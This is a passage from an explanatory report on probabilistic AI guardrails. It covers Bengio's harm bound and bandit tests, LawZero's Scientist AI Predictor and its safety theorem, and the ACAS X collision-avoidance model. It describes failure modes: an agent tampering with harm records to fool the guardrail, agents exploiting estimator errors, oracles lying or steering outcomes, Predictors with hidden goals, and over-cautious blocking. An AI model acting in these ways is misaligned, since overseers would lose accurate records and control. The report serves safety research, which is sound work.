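A simpler rule works if the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and no two theories are identical. The posterior of the true theory then approaches 1. The guardrail can use the single theory with the largest product of posterior and probability of harm, which is C for the new drug. After some number N of observations, the probability of harm under that theory is never lower than the true probability (Proposition 3.3). But the proposition gives no value for N, so the hospital could not tell when it had collected enough data. The data an agent gathers by acting are also rarely independent.

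### When the true theory has a small prior

Nobody knows P(i*) unless all the theories have the same prior, because nobody knows which theory is true. In practice, a designer has to work out which priors a given α covers. The guarantee holds if the true theory's prior is above α/δ, which is 1% when α = 0.001 and δ = 0.1.

If the hospital had a million equally likely theories, α would have to be below one in ten million. Relatively few observations could still remove the false theories, because the effects of successive observations multiply. If each observation halves the probability of every false theory relative to the true one, five observations are enough for a set of three theories, and 24 are enough for a set of a million.

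The guardrail can be too cautious because some false theories fit everything observed so far as well as the true one does. Suppose one theory says that the drug kills anyone with a certain rare gene, and no patient has yet had that gene. Treating other patients doesn't change this theory's probability relative to the true theory's, so the guardrail still blocks the drug for the first patient with the gene. For any action nobody has tried, a set of a million theories will nearly always include one that leads the guardrail to block it. Bengio and colleagues list this excess caution first among their open problems.

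They suggest adding a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. Cohen and Hutter (2020) had already analysed such an agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. It collects the most probable theories until they cover a fixed share of the posterior, and plans for the worst of them. When its theories suggest that the mentor could do better, it may hand over the decision. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks less and less often. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent asks when a situation is unlike those it has asked about before, and the aim is to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor would. For the patient with the rare gene, a doctor would decide, which at least leaves the untested case to a person, though the doctor may not know the answer either.

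### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a toy bandit problem small enough for exact calculation. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses one of several arms and receives a random reward. Here there were ten arms, each with ten yes-or-no features that the agent could see. An arm's average reward was the number of features it had from a hidden list. The agent had 2¹⁰ = 1,024 theories with equal priors, one for each possible list.

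If a reward exceeded a limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The researchers set the limit at roughly the average reward of the best arm, so the most rewarding arms were also the most dangerous, much as profit can conflict with safety. Episodes lasted at most 25 steps and ended early if the guardrail rejected every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and compared four guardrails, each of which rejected an arm if it estimated that the risk of explosion was above a threshold.

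| Guardrail | Estimate of the risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "Cheating" | The risk under the true hidden list | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, many at 10% |
| Average | The average over all theories | No deaths at low thresholds, many at higher ones, and generally less reward than the cheating guardrail |
| Plausible set | The highest estimate in the plausible set | With α near 1, few rejections and many deaths. With α near 0, almost everything rejected, with few deaths and little reward |
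| Independent-data rule | The theory with the largest product of posterior and risk | About as cautious as the plausible set with a low α |

Even the cheating guardrail let many agents die at the 10% threshold, because twenty-five actions in a row, each with a 10% risk of death, would kill an agent 93% of the time.

With intermediate values of α, the plausible set did about as well as the plain average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse. This is disappointing for the more elaborate method, but the test favoured the average. The hidden list came from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior, so the averaged probabilities were well calibrated from the start.

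The theorem was also of little practical use here. Each list had a prior of 1/1,024, so a 90% guarantee needed α below about 0.0001, and a guardrail with α near 0 rejected almost every arm. When α was large, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of arms that had a 50% chance of exploding.

A later experiment shows that caution can prevent catastrophes when the prior is wrong. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a bandit with two arms. In risky worlds, the arm with the higher reward sometimes caused a catastrophe, a loss of 1,000 points. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that started with a 1% prior on being in a risky world suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs. A cautious agent, which planned for the worse of the two kinds of world without assigning them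 probabilities, suffered one in 4% of runs. When 99% of worlds were safe, the cautious agent typically fell about 40 points short of the best possible score, while a Bayesian agent with the right prior fell 0.4 points short. Both agents included the true world among those they considered, so the harm bound would cover this case too if α were small enough.

### When every theory is false

All the paper's guarantees require the true theory to have a prior above zero. An example in the appendix shows what can happen otherwise. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent gives credence only to two theories, one on which heads comes up 60% of the time and one on which it comes up 40%. The posterior swings between them forever and comes arbitrarily close to certainty in each. If heads means harm and α is 0.03, the 60% theory drops out of the plausible set whenever tails are ahead by nine or more. The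 bound is then 40%, although the true risk is 50%. This is certain to happen if the coin is flipped enough times.

More often, one false theory is closer to the truth than the others, and the posterior settles on it. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, explains that the posterior's ranges for unknown quantities then contain the right values less often than they should, and that more data generally doesn't help. Suppose the hospital's theories about patients with a negative allergy test omit the second drug and differ only in the single rate of harm they assign to all these patients. As records accumulate, the posterior will concentrate near the average rate of 0.5%, and the guardrail will give a bound of about 0.5% even for patients on both drugs, whose risk is at least 10%.

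*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measures a similar effect in certificates for the reliability of AI agents, which rest on a fitted model but do not use Bayes' rule. Each certificate gives a lower bound on reliability that should hold 95% of the time. When the model was correct, the bound held 94% to 96% of the time. The paper also constructs a case in which the model is wrong but the statistics it relies on look the same, so no test of those statistics could reveal the error. In that case, the bound held 36% of the time with data from 250 missions and 1% with data from 2,000.

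Statisticians have developed partial remedies. Jewson describes one that gives the data less weight by raising the likelihood, the probability that a theory gives to the data, to a power below 1. With a power of 1/2 and equal priors, theory C's posterior rises from 5% to 14%, enough to put it in the plausible set even at α = 0.1. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) proposes a posterior that, when no single theory is right, settles on the mixture of theories that predicts best. Both methods keep more theories under consideration, but neither can add the second drug to theories that have no variable for it.

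A more radical solution is to include every theory that a computer could express. Cohen and Hutter point out that it would then be safe to assume the truth is on the list. But nobody could compute the posterior over that list, and each theory's prior would be tiny. If the prior halves with every bit needed to write a theory down, a true theory of 1,000 bits has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and α has to be smaller still. The hospital would be protected against a missing theory, but it would need enormous amounts of data before the guardrail allowed anything.

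Theories can also leave things open on purpose. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study hypotheses that describe only part of the world and leave the rest to an imagined adversary. For example, a hospital's theory could give the risk for patients who take no other medicine and make no claim about other patients. The theory would only have to be consistent with the truth, not complete. The guardrail would then assume the worst for those other patients, which brings back some of the excess caution. This approach is also hard to compute. Kosoy and Pathak found a learning method that runs in a reasonable time for one special case, but proved that several slightly more general cases are NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method for them.

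### Calculating the bound

A computer can check 1,024 theories one by one, but not all the theories that might explain a patient's illness. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio expects to train neural networks to estimate the posteriors. With more computing power, such estimates can approach the exact posterior even without more data. Language models have since become better at this kind of estimation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that, on a test task where no formula gives the answer, a model that could run Python code came close to the correct posterior and did as well as an ideal reasoner.

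The guardrail must also find the most cautious theory in the plausible set, which Bengio and colleagues expect to be much harder than estimating the posterior. Missing a theory is dangerous because it can lower the bound but never raise it. If the search misses theory C, the bound for the new drug is 1% when it should be 30%. The paper also leaves open how to stop an agent from learning to exploit the estimator's errors. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor design that deals with approximation errors by adding safety margins and declining to answer when uncertainty is large.

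The search helps human overseers because the guardrail can show them which theory led it to block a drug. If that theory is readable, which the theorem doesn't require, a pharmacist may be able to rule it out, either directly or by ordering a test. An approval is harder to check, because the pharmacist would have to think of a dangerous theory that the search missed or that was never on the list.

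### Harm and recorded harm

The data contain only the harm that somebody recorded. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that differ only in what makes H true. In the first, H is true when harm has occurred, and in the second, H is true when the records show that it has. While the records are accurate, the two theories make the same predictions, so the data cannot favour either. The first time the records are wrong, the data fit the second theory better, and the posterior probability of the first may collapse.

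An agent could exploit this by tampering with the records. The paper proposes choosing a very small α, so that both theories are likely to stay in the plausible set as long as the records are accurate. If the first theory also counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt. This works only if the records were accurate to begin with. If a hospital has never recorded harm that appears after patients go home, it has been collecting evidence for the second theory, and its guardrail may come to ignore that harm.

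## Scientist AI: a learned predictor meant to report honest probabilities

The harm bound assumes an oracle that computes exact posteriors. LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, wants to train a neural network that approximates this oracle. It calls the design Scientist AI and the network the Predictor. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026), Bengio and colleagues describe the design and argue that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor.

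The design responds to concerns about how companies train language models. A model first learns to imitate human writing, which is full of drives such as self-preservation. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for answers people like or for results it achieves. Bengio and colleagues think both stages can give a system goals that nobody chose, which they call implicit agency. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson et al., 2026) divides agency into affordances (means of acting), goal-directedness and intelligence. LawZero wants a highly intelligent system with few affordances and no goals.

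### Statements as variables

Every variable in Scientist AI's world model is a true-or-false statement in ordinary language, mathematics or code, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". The Predictor takes a statement and some context and returns a probability that the statement is true. Training pushes this probability towards the posterior, given all the training data and a prior that favours causal models with short descriptions.

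This removes one limit of the hospital's four-variable network, which had no variable for the second drug. Any interaction that someone could describe in a sentence is already a variable here. Like the harm bound, the design still assumes that one of the models it considers is correct. Bengio and colleagues think this is reasonable because computer code can express every known scientific theory. The variable for the second drug also helps only if the system considers it when someone asks about the patient.

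Most training data consists of things people wrote, many of them false. A step called contextualization makes each record true by distinguishing "someone claimed X" from "X". For example, the system learns that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward, not that the Earth actually does so. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements go into the data as plain facts. Everything else goes in as a *communication act*, with its source and date. Bengio and colleagues list what contextualization must achieve but give no algorithm for it.

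When a record shows that someone claimed X, the Predictor must also consider "X is true" as a possible part of the explanation. This unobserved statement is called a latent variable. The Predictor therefore has to assign a probability to X itself, even in fields like politics where the data contain few verified facts. If many people claim that the Earth is flat, a shared false belief may explain their claims better than a flat Earth would. Because "someone claimed X" and "X is true" are written differently, a user can later ask about X itself rather than what people would say about it.

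### One query through the system

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a toy example in which a user asks whether three steps, X, Y and Z, would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin.

The Predictor can answer at once, but Bengio and colleagues expect such quick answers to be incoherent at times. For a more careful answer, a second trained model, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that bear on the question. Suppose it proposes "the compound survives step Z" (this part of the example is invented). The Predictor gives that statement a probability of 0.6. It gives the recipe a 0.9 chance of working if the compound survives and a 0.025 chance if it doesn't. The answer is

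0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.025 = 0.55

or 55%, the figure in LawZero's example. This is the law of total probability, P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z), where z runs over the possible states of the latent variable. A real query would involve far too many latent statements to add up, so the Explainer samples a few small sets of them and the system averages the results. It can show the user the statements along with the answer.

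Ordinary program code, called the scaffold, then decides whether to release the 55%. It queries the same Predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. In LawZero's example, the probability of harm after a release is 30%. If we assume it is 1% otherwise, releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42. That is above the threshold, so the user gets "noprediction" instead.

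The hospital guardrail limited the risk itself, whereas this one limits how much an answer *adds* to the risk, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). If the harm had a 29% chance of happening anyway, the answer would raise the odds by only 5%, and the system might well release it. This rule makes sense where withholding an answer is safe, but less sense in a hospital, where withholding a warning about two drugs could itself hurt someone. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

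### Training without a stake in the outcome

A well-known flaw in earlier ideas for AI oracles is that a system rewarded in training for predicting the future correctly can improve its score by changing the future. LawZero compares this to a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and then throws the game. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio said such an oracle might lie to get more computing power, or might favour a world without people because it would be easier to predict.

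LawZero therefore requires training to be *consequence-invariant*. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and no score, update or choice between versions may depend on the consequences of people using its answers. The Predictor may still learn to predict those consequences, and engineers may record what happened after a release and add it to the data for a later training run. But the rule excludes a lot of normal product development, such as keeping whichever version worked out best for customers, because that selects for consequences.

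Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the requirement, which they illustrate with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The forecasts influence the moves, so a scheming Predictor could steer the number to +10 by forecasting "up" whenever it was lower and "down" whenever it was higher. Now suppose that nothing in the prior distinguishes up from down. A consequence-invariant Predictor must then treat mirror-image positions as mirror images:

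P(up | position z) = 1 − P(up | position −z)

Any pull towards +10 must come with an equal pull towards −10, so the Predictor can't steer the number to +10 from every starting point. It could still steer the number to zero, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the world has, and the paper doesn't analyse that.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior has this property. A half-trained Predictor won't have it, because its errors will be lopsided. They therefore require only that the *training process* treat mirror-image Predictors alike. They admit this is hard to test from a system's behaviour. They also leave open exactly how the mathematical property relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences.

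Some forecasts change the outcome they predict, even when nobody intends it. If voters trust the system, its election forecast may decide the result. The scaffold therefore searches for a forecast that the Predictor would still give after accounting for its release. There may be several such forecasts, and choosing between them gives real power over events. LawZero wants explicit, audited code to make that choice, for example by selecting the forecast with the lowest predicted harm.

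### The safety theorem

Training might still pass through a dangerous Predictor by accident on its way to the posterior. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. Their theorem says that, at every step of training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

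Both factors depend on the loss, which measures how far a Predictor is from the posterior. All the networks that could result from setting the weights at random, before any training, can be sorted into bands with similar loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band. C_bad is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share of a band. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

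The proof is short. After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C_bad times what it was before, and so at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is a weighted average over the bands, so it can't exceed C_bad × R_shell either. This proves the bound, but not that the two factors are small. Bengio and colleagues offer arguments that they are, and acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either factor in practice.

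Their argument about R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, each over 100 critical turns of conversation. Its guardrail would have to wrongly approve all 10,000 turns. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of Predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

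Bengio and colleagues call the figure illustrative and point out that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Without independence, though, the figure could be very different. A network that misunderstands one concept, say emotional dependence, may make the same mistake in all 10,000 turns. If the errors always occurred together, the share would be one in a hundred. A simpler fault would disable the guardrail. A Predictor that ignored whether an answer had been released would give the same probability of harm either way, so the guardrail would detect no added risk and block nothing. Training has to include questions about harm, so it penalises this fault, but the fault requires no coordination.

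In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio asked, "What evil can come from a randomly initialised neural net?" A typical one produces nonsense and can do very little harm. But the theorem also covers the low-loss bands, where a random network would be a capable predictor by luck. Nobody will ever draw such a network by chance, so nobody can count how many are dangerous. The paper suggests searching for dangerous Predictors with similar losses. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it.

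The argument about C_bad relies on consequence-invariance. Since training never rewards outcomes, it does not directly favor dangerous Predictors, and any concentration on them would have to be accidental. This is a good reason to expect less danger than from reinforcement learning, but it does not provide an estimate of C_bad, and the product is only useful if C_bad is much smaller than 1/R_shell. According to an appendix to the paper, dangerous Predictors may also be less rare if harmful errors barely affect the loss.

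LawZero says in its press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". That fairly summarises the hope for the probabilities themselves, since deception would make them less accurate. But users do face a trade-off, because the guardrail makes the system safer by withholding answers.

### Safe according to the posterior

The definition of a dangerous Predictor takes the probability of harm from the posterior, not from the real world. If the two drugs interact but nothing in the training data suggests it, a Predictor that reproduced the posterior perfectly would understate the risk of giving both and still count as safe. The earlier harm bound would block an action if any plausible theory predicted a disaster, while this guardrail uses the average over the posterior.

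A guardrail that used the exact posterior might also fail, because it checks answers one at a time. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01, and the increases added up, the odds would rise about 22,000-fold without any single answer looking risky. Bengio and colleagues therefore separately assume that the ideal system would be safe over its whole period of use. With that assumption and enough computing power, the real system approaches the ideal one, and this conclusion doesn't depend on C_bad or R_shell.

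The theorem addresses only the danger that the Predictor itself develops hidden goals. The paper excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, misuse of honest answers, agents built on top of the Predictor, hostile queries, and interactions among multiple Predictors. It also assumes that nobody has rigged the prior or the data. For a hospital, honest mistakes are probably the most important omission, because a Predictor with no hidden goals could still miss a drug interaction.

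### Beliefs that cannot be put into words

The paper also leaves partly open the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which Paul Christiano and colleagues described in 2021. An AI system may have an accurate internal model of the world and still give answers that don't reflect it. People can train the system to give the answers they would give, but they have no labelled examples of what its internal model represents.

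LawZero proposes making the latent variables readable, so that a user can ask about a statement such as "X is true" directly. The final prediction depends on the probabilities of these latent statements, so a made-up explanation should make the Predictor less accurate. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) accepts that the system might have knowledge it doesn't report, but claims that, with enough data and computing power, it won't be confidently wrong about anything that follows from the data. Because future harm is rarely certain, one asks whether the posterior probability of harm lies between, say, 0.9 and 0.95, a question with a definite answer. If the system doesn't give that answer, a guardrail can block the proposed action.

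This guarantee holds for typical queries, but Bengio and colleagues note that the Predictor may be overconfident on rare ones. An agent trying to get past the guardrail would look for those queries. Bengio and colleagues also concede that a network could contain beliefs that no sentence expresses. They expect that a hidden goal would either show up in the Explainer's statements or require many coordinated errors, so the argument again depends on R_shell.

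When an audience member asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio mentioned that the meaning of the latent statements could drift. LawZero argues that an odd hidden meaning would fit the data badly, because "X is true" has to fit measurements, translations, paraphrases and contradictions all at once. That seems right for odd meanings, but "careful experts would conclude X" fits almost all the same records as "X is true". The two differ only where the experts are wrong, much as harm and recorded harm differed for the earlier guardrail. Bengio proposes checking the Predictor's meanings against those of a normal language model, but this test might miss drift towards expert opinion, since language models also learned from what people write.

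Some evidence suggests that ordinary language models' stated probabilities help predict their behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred an underlying belief from models' answers to probability questions, then used it to predict their decisions. The inferred belief explained 60% to 90% of the variation in decisions for highly capable models, and much less for weaker models. The result doesn't cover models with a reason to hide something.

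### How explicit is the model?

The theory behind Scientist AI uses causal models, each a program that specifies how every variable depends on others. The Predictor is supposed to approximate an average over all these programs without anyone writing them out, and whatever it learns about causes is in its weights. A pharmacist therefore has no complete graph to read, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues rank learned models of this kind mostly below audited ones.

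For a single query, the system can produce something like a small Bayesian network. The Explainer supplies the variables, sometimes with arrows between them, and the Predictor supplies the probabilities. In the toxin example, a chemist could see that the answer depends on whether the compound survives step Z and check the sum. The chemist could dispute the 0.6 but couldn't look up where it came from. LawZero describes the predictions as "transparent, auditable and verifiable". By this report's standards, the statements are open to people and the arithmetic is verifiable, but the individual probabilities are neither open to people nor verifiable.

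An outsider who doesn't know the truth can still check whether a predictor's probabilities agree with one another. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) ran this check on seven language models that had no Scientist AI training. Each model read records, such as a news source's past reports. In separate conversations, it then gave the probability of a claim, the probability that the source was careful, and the probability of the claim if the source was careful and if it was not. By the law of total probability, the first answer should match the value calculated from the others.

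The answers differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5, the two most coherent models. For the least coherent, Claude Haiku 5.5, the gap was 0.37 log-odds, or about nine percentage points near a probability of 50%. The models did well when the question stated every number, but some did much worse when they had to combine several linked claims from verbal descriptions, which is closer to the task the Predictor would do for the Explainer.

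Incoherence was a useful warning sign. Where a model's two answers were far apart, its direct answer was on average two to five times as far from the truth as where they agreed. But coherent answers can still be wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from its calculated ones by 0.08 log-odds on average and from the truth by 0.34. Calculating an answer through latent statements didn't reliably make it more accurate either. Where the two answers were far apart, the calculated one was usually better for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the direct one had the smaller average error for Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Training a model to be consistent could therefore move a good answer towards a bad one.

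### Objections from outside

Scientist AI learns from a fixed dataset, but the data include experimental results and a great deal of writing about causes, so the Predictor can learn some things about cause and effect that observation alone can't settle. For questions that nobody has tested, it can only report that it is uncertain. When the interviewer Rob Wiblin raised a similar limitation, Bengio replied that a good predictor can estimate how informative an experiment would be, so a later system could choose experiments that are both informative and safe. The theorem doesn't cover that later system, because it would be an agent.

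Wiblin also doubted that a system trained this way would be good at practical tasks. Earlier language models knew a lot but could hardly use a web page until developers trained them to act. Bengio would train the Predictor on records of what other agents did and what happened next. This should teach it a good deal, but nobody has shown that it would do practical tasks as well as a system that learns from its own mistakes.

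The verified facts in the data would come mostly from mathematics, programming and science, while many of the questions people care about concern politics or psychology. Wiblin could imagine the system's ability to tell what is true carrying over to those fields, but also "completely falling apart". Bengio expects that, if this transfer failed, the Predictor would give probabilities far from 0 and 1, and the guardrail would be cautious. But in an unfamiliar field, a network can also give probabilities near 0 or 1 that are wrong. The paper lists the transfer to new fields among its assumptions.

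Bengio says that training a Scientist AI would cost about as much as training an ordinary model of the same size, so a company that wanted a guardrail as capable as the model it guards would roughly double its computing bill. Training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions of dollars. At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and was hoping for hundreds of millions from governments. A cheaper guardrail may be enough, since it only has to predict harm, but Bengio agrees that a much smarter agent could find its weak points.

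Wiblin asked why companies weren't already investing in the approach if, as Bengio believes, it might produce more capable models. Bengio answered that they hadn't yet seen the mathematics and were too busy competing to consider a different method. His explanation may be right, but it isn't evidence that the models would be more capable.

### From predictor to agent

LawZero first intends to use the Predictor as a guardrail for other companies' agents. In the interview, Bengio described a further step of turning the Predictor itself into an agent, by using it to estimate the probability that an action achieves the user's goal without breaking a safety rule, and then choosing actions with a high probability. Bengio now presents this conversion as part of the plan, although critics of earlier oracle proposals had warned that oracles would be too easy to turn into agents.

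As with the earlier guardrail, the part that chooses actions could learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. Bengio proposes training one network to choose actions and serve as the guardrail. The network would also estimate the uncertainty of its own outputs, and training would avoid pushing the choice of actions into areas where the guardrail's uncertainty is high. This should help with errors that the network marks as uncertain, but it can't help with errors made with high confidence, and a shared network may make the same errors in both roles.

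Bengio said that the same kind of mathematics would provide guarantees for the agent. The July paper, published after the interview, doesn't include those guarantees. Its analysis doesn't cover training the Predictor on the results of its own actions, which the paper warns would bring back the pressure the design is meant to remove. LawZero describes agents as a subject of current research.

### What LawZero has tested

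The July paper contains no experiments, and LawZero's research list, as of late November 2026, included no test of the Predictor. The experimental paper on the list shows that language models can detect when someone has disturbed their internal activity.

Bengio described two kinds of experiment in the interview. In one, LawZero would train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare their honesty and ability with those of ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would take a large existing model and continue training it with the new objective. The second is far cheaper, but the mathematical guarantees no longer apply, because they require a Predictor that didn't start out as a language model. The researchers would check whether deception falls as training continues, without a loss of ability. They have already found that ability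 is hard to measure, since most open-weight models score lower on benchmarks after a little further training on any data, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to the tests.

LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

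## ACAS X: aircraft collision avoidance computed from a probabilistic model

LawZero has not yet published a test of its Predictor, but aviation regulators have already approved a safety system whose decisions come from an explicit probabilistic model. The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. It acts in roughly the last minute before a possible collision, when flight planning and air traffic control have failed to keep the aircraft apart. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory led its early development for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which wanted a successor to TCAS, carried by large airliners since the 1990s.

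TCAS consists of hand-written rules. It projects both aircraft forward in straight lines and assumes that the pilot will respond to an advisory after exactly five seconds. In 2002 two airliners approached each other over Überlingen in Germany, and TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The crew told to climb obeyed an air traffic controller instead and descended, and the aircraft collided. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) says that TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing its advice to the other crew, but its rules didn't allow for this. TCAS also raises many needless alerts. In some situations more than 80% of alerts occur during normal, safe procedures. Engineers found it hard to fix such faults one at a time, because changing one rule could affect safety and alert rates in ways they couldn't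 easily predict.

### Two aircraft as a Markov decision process

Kochenderfer and colleagues replaced the rules with a Markov decision process, a model made up of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a penalty for each outcome. The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, describes an encounter with five variables: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the current advisory, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The time variable represents all the horizontal motion, which a climb or descent hardly affects.

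The model uses probabilities for what the designers couldn't know. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model gives the other aircraft, the intruder, random accelerations centred on zero. It gives a pilot who hasn't yet responded the same chance of starting to respond each second. If that chance were one in five (an invented figure), about a third of pilots would still not have responded after five seconds.

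The designers assigned a large penalty to a near collision and small penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. These penalties are the system's safety specification. They define how much extra risk is worth accepting to avoid a needless alert, but they set no limit on the probability of harm.

### Working backwards from the collision

A method called dynamic programming finds the cheapest action in every state. It starts at the moment of possible collision, where the costs are known, and works back one step at a time:

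Q(s, a) = cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the expected cost of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The sum is over the possible next states s′, and the minimum is over the actions a′ available in s′.

In a toy version with invented numbers, the intruder flies level and altitude comes in steps. The penalty is 1,000 for being at the same altitude when the time runs out and 10 for each second of advisory. Without an advisory, the aircraft stays at its altitude with probability 0.8 and moves one step up or down with probability 0.1 each. With a "climb" advisory, it moves up with probability 0.8, stays with probability 0.19 and moves down with probability 0.01.

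| Seconds left | Steps above the intruder | Cost of no advisory | Cost of "climb" | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 800 | 200 | Climb |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 20 | Climb |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 10 | No advisory |
| 2 | 1 | 36 | 15.8 | Climb |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 10.2 | No advisory |

The last two rows use the results of the first three. For example, when the aircraft is two steps above the intruder with two seconds left, it has a 10% chance of drifting down to one step above. The best action there has a cost of 20, so the cost of giving no advisory now is 0.1 × 20 = 2. Waiting has a lower cost because the system can still advise a climb one second later.

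The real model had as many as 10 million states in 2012. A desktop computer solved it in about ten minutes and produced a table of about 300 MB. The solution surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. When two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude with time to spare, it is often best to delay the alert until it becomes clear which will end up higher, but TCAS had no such delay.

### Looking up an advisory in flight

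The aircraft carries the table but not the model used to compute it. Every second, a tracking program turns noisy sensor readings into a set of possible states with probabilities. For each action, the system averages the table's costs over those states, then picks the action with the lowest average.

Suppose that in the toy example, with two seconds left, the sensors give a 60% chance that the aircraft is two steps above the intruder and a 40% chance that it is one step above. The expected cost is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 36 = 15.6 for no advisory and 0.6 × 10.2 + 0.4 × 15.8 ≈ 12.4 for "climb". The system therefore advises a climb, even though no advisory has the lower cost in the more probable state. This calculation assumes that the uncertainty will vanish after the next second, so it only approximates the best decision under noisy sensing.

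Some requirements didn't fit into the model, so the designers made the system add further penalties during the lookup. One penalty stops it from advising a descent close to the ground. Another makes two equipped aircraft choose compatible manoeuvres. One aircraft picks first and sends a message such as "do not climb", and the other's system then adds a large penalty to climbing.

A person can check each cost in the toy table by hand, but the full table holds 300 MB of them, too many to read, so engineers plot slices of it and study individual encounters. Pilots don't check the advice. Airlines train them to follow it immediately, even against a controller's instructions, because there is no time to do anything else. Oversight therefore happens before and after the flight. Committees of regulators, manufacturers, pilots and controllers review the design beforehand. The equipment broadcasts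 every advisory to the ground, and analysts later look for patterns that call for a change in the system, the procedures or the training.

### Testing the model against radar records

If engineers tested the table only in the model that produced it, they would repeat any mistake in that model. They therefore built separate *encounter models*, which describe how aircraft behave near one another. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) used 427,367 encounters recorded by 134 radar sites, while one 1980s model used 1,683.

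An encounter model usually consists of two Bayesian networks. An algorithm can learn their arrows and probabilities from the radar tracks. The first network generates a starting situation and captures relationships such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster. The second generates each moment from the one before it. Engineers draw many encounters from the networks and simulate each one with and without the collision avoidance system. They count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

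In the 2012 tests, ACAS X cut the risk of a near collision to 4.8% of the risk with no system, compared with about 9% for TCAS. ACAS X therefore removed nearly half of the risk that remained with TCAS. It also issued 40% fewer alerts overall. When the designers replayed more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had raised an alert, they found that ACAS X did worse than TCAS on approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, where it issued 2,783 more advisories, an increase of over a third.

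The cause was misspecification. Two crews landing side by side intend to stay on their own paths, but the Markov model has no variable for intentions, so it assigns some probability to each aircraft swerving towards the other. The designers had left parallel approaches out because they carry little risk unless someone makes a mistake. This omission made the system too cautious, unlike the missing drug in the hospital model, which made that guardrail too permissive.

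Near collisions are so rare that random sampling is impractical, since measuring a probability of one in a billion would require simulating billions of encounters. Engineers instead generate dangerous encounters more often than they occur and correct for this in the result. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes another method, which uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely sequence of events leading to a near collision. Both methods depend on the encounter model being right about rare behaviour, and even 427,367 encounters provide little data on it.

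Flight tests can reveal faults in the simulations, although they cannot measure rare risks reliably either. The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters, and airline pilots then used the system across the United States for nine months. According to Katz and colleagues, this evaluation led to changes in the traffic alerts and the tracking program. Computing a table took ten minutes, but repeatedly testing and adjusting the system took 15 months.

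### Proofs and 15 billion counterexamples

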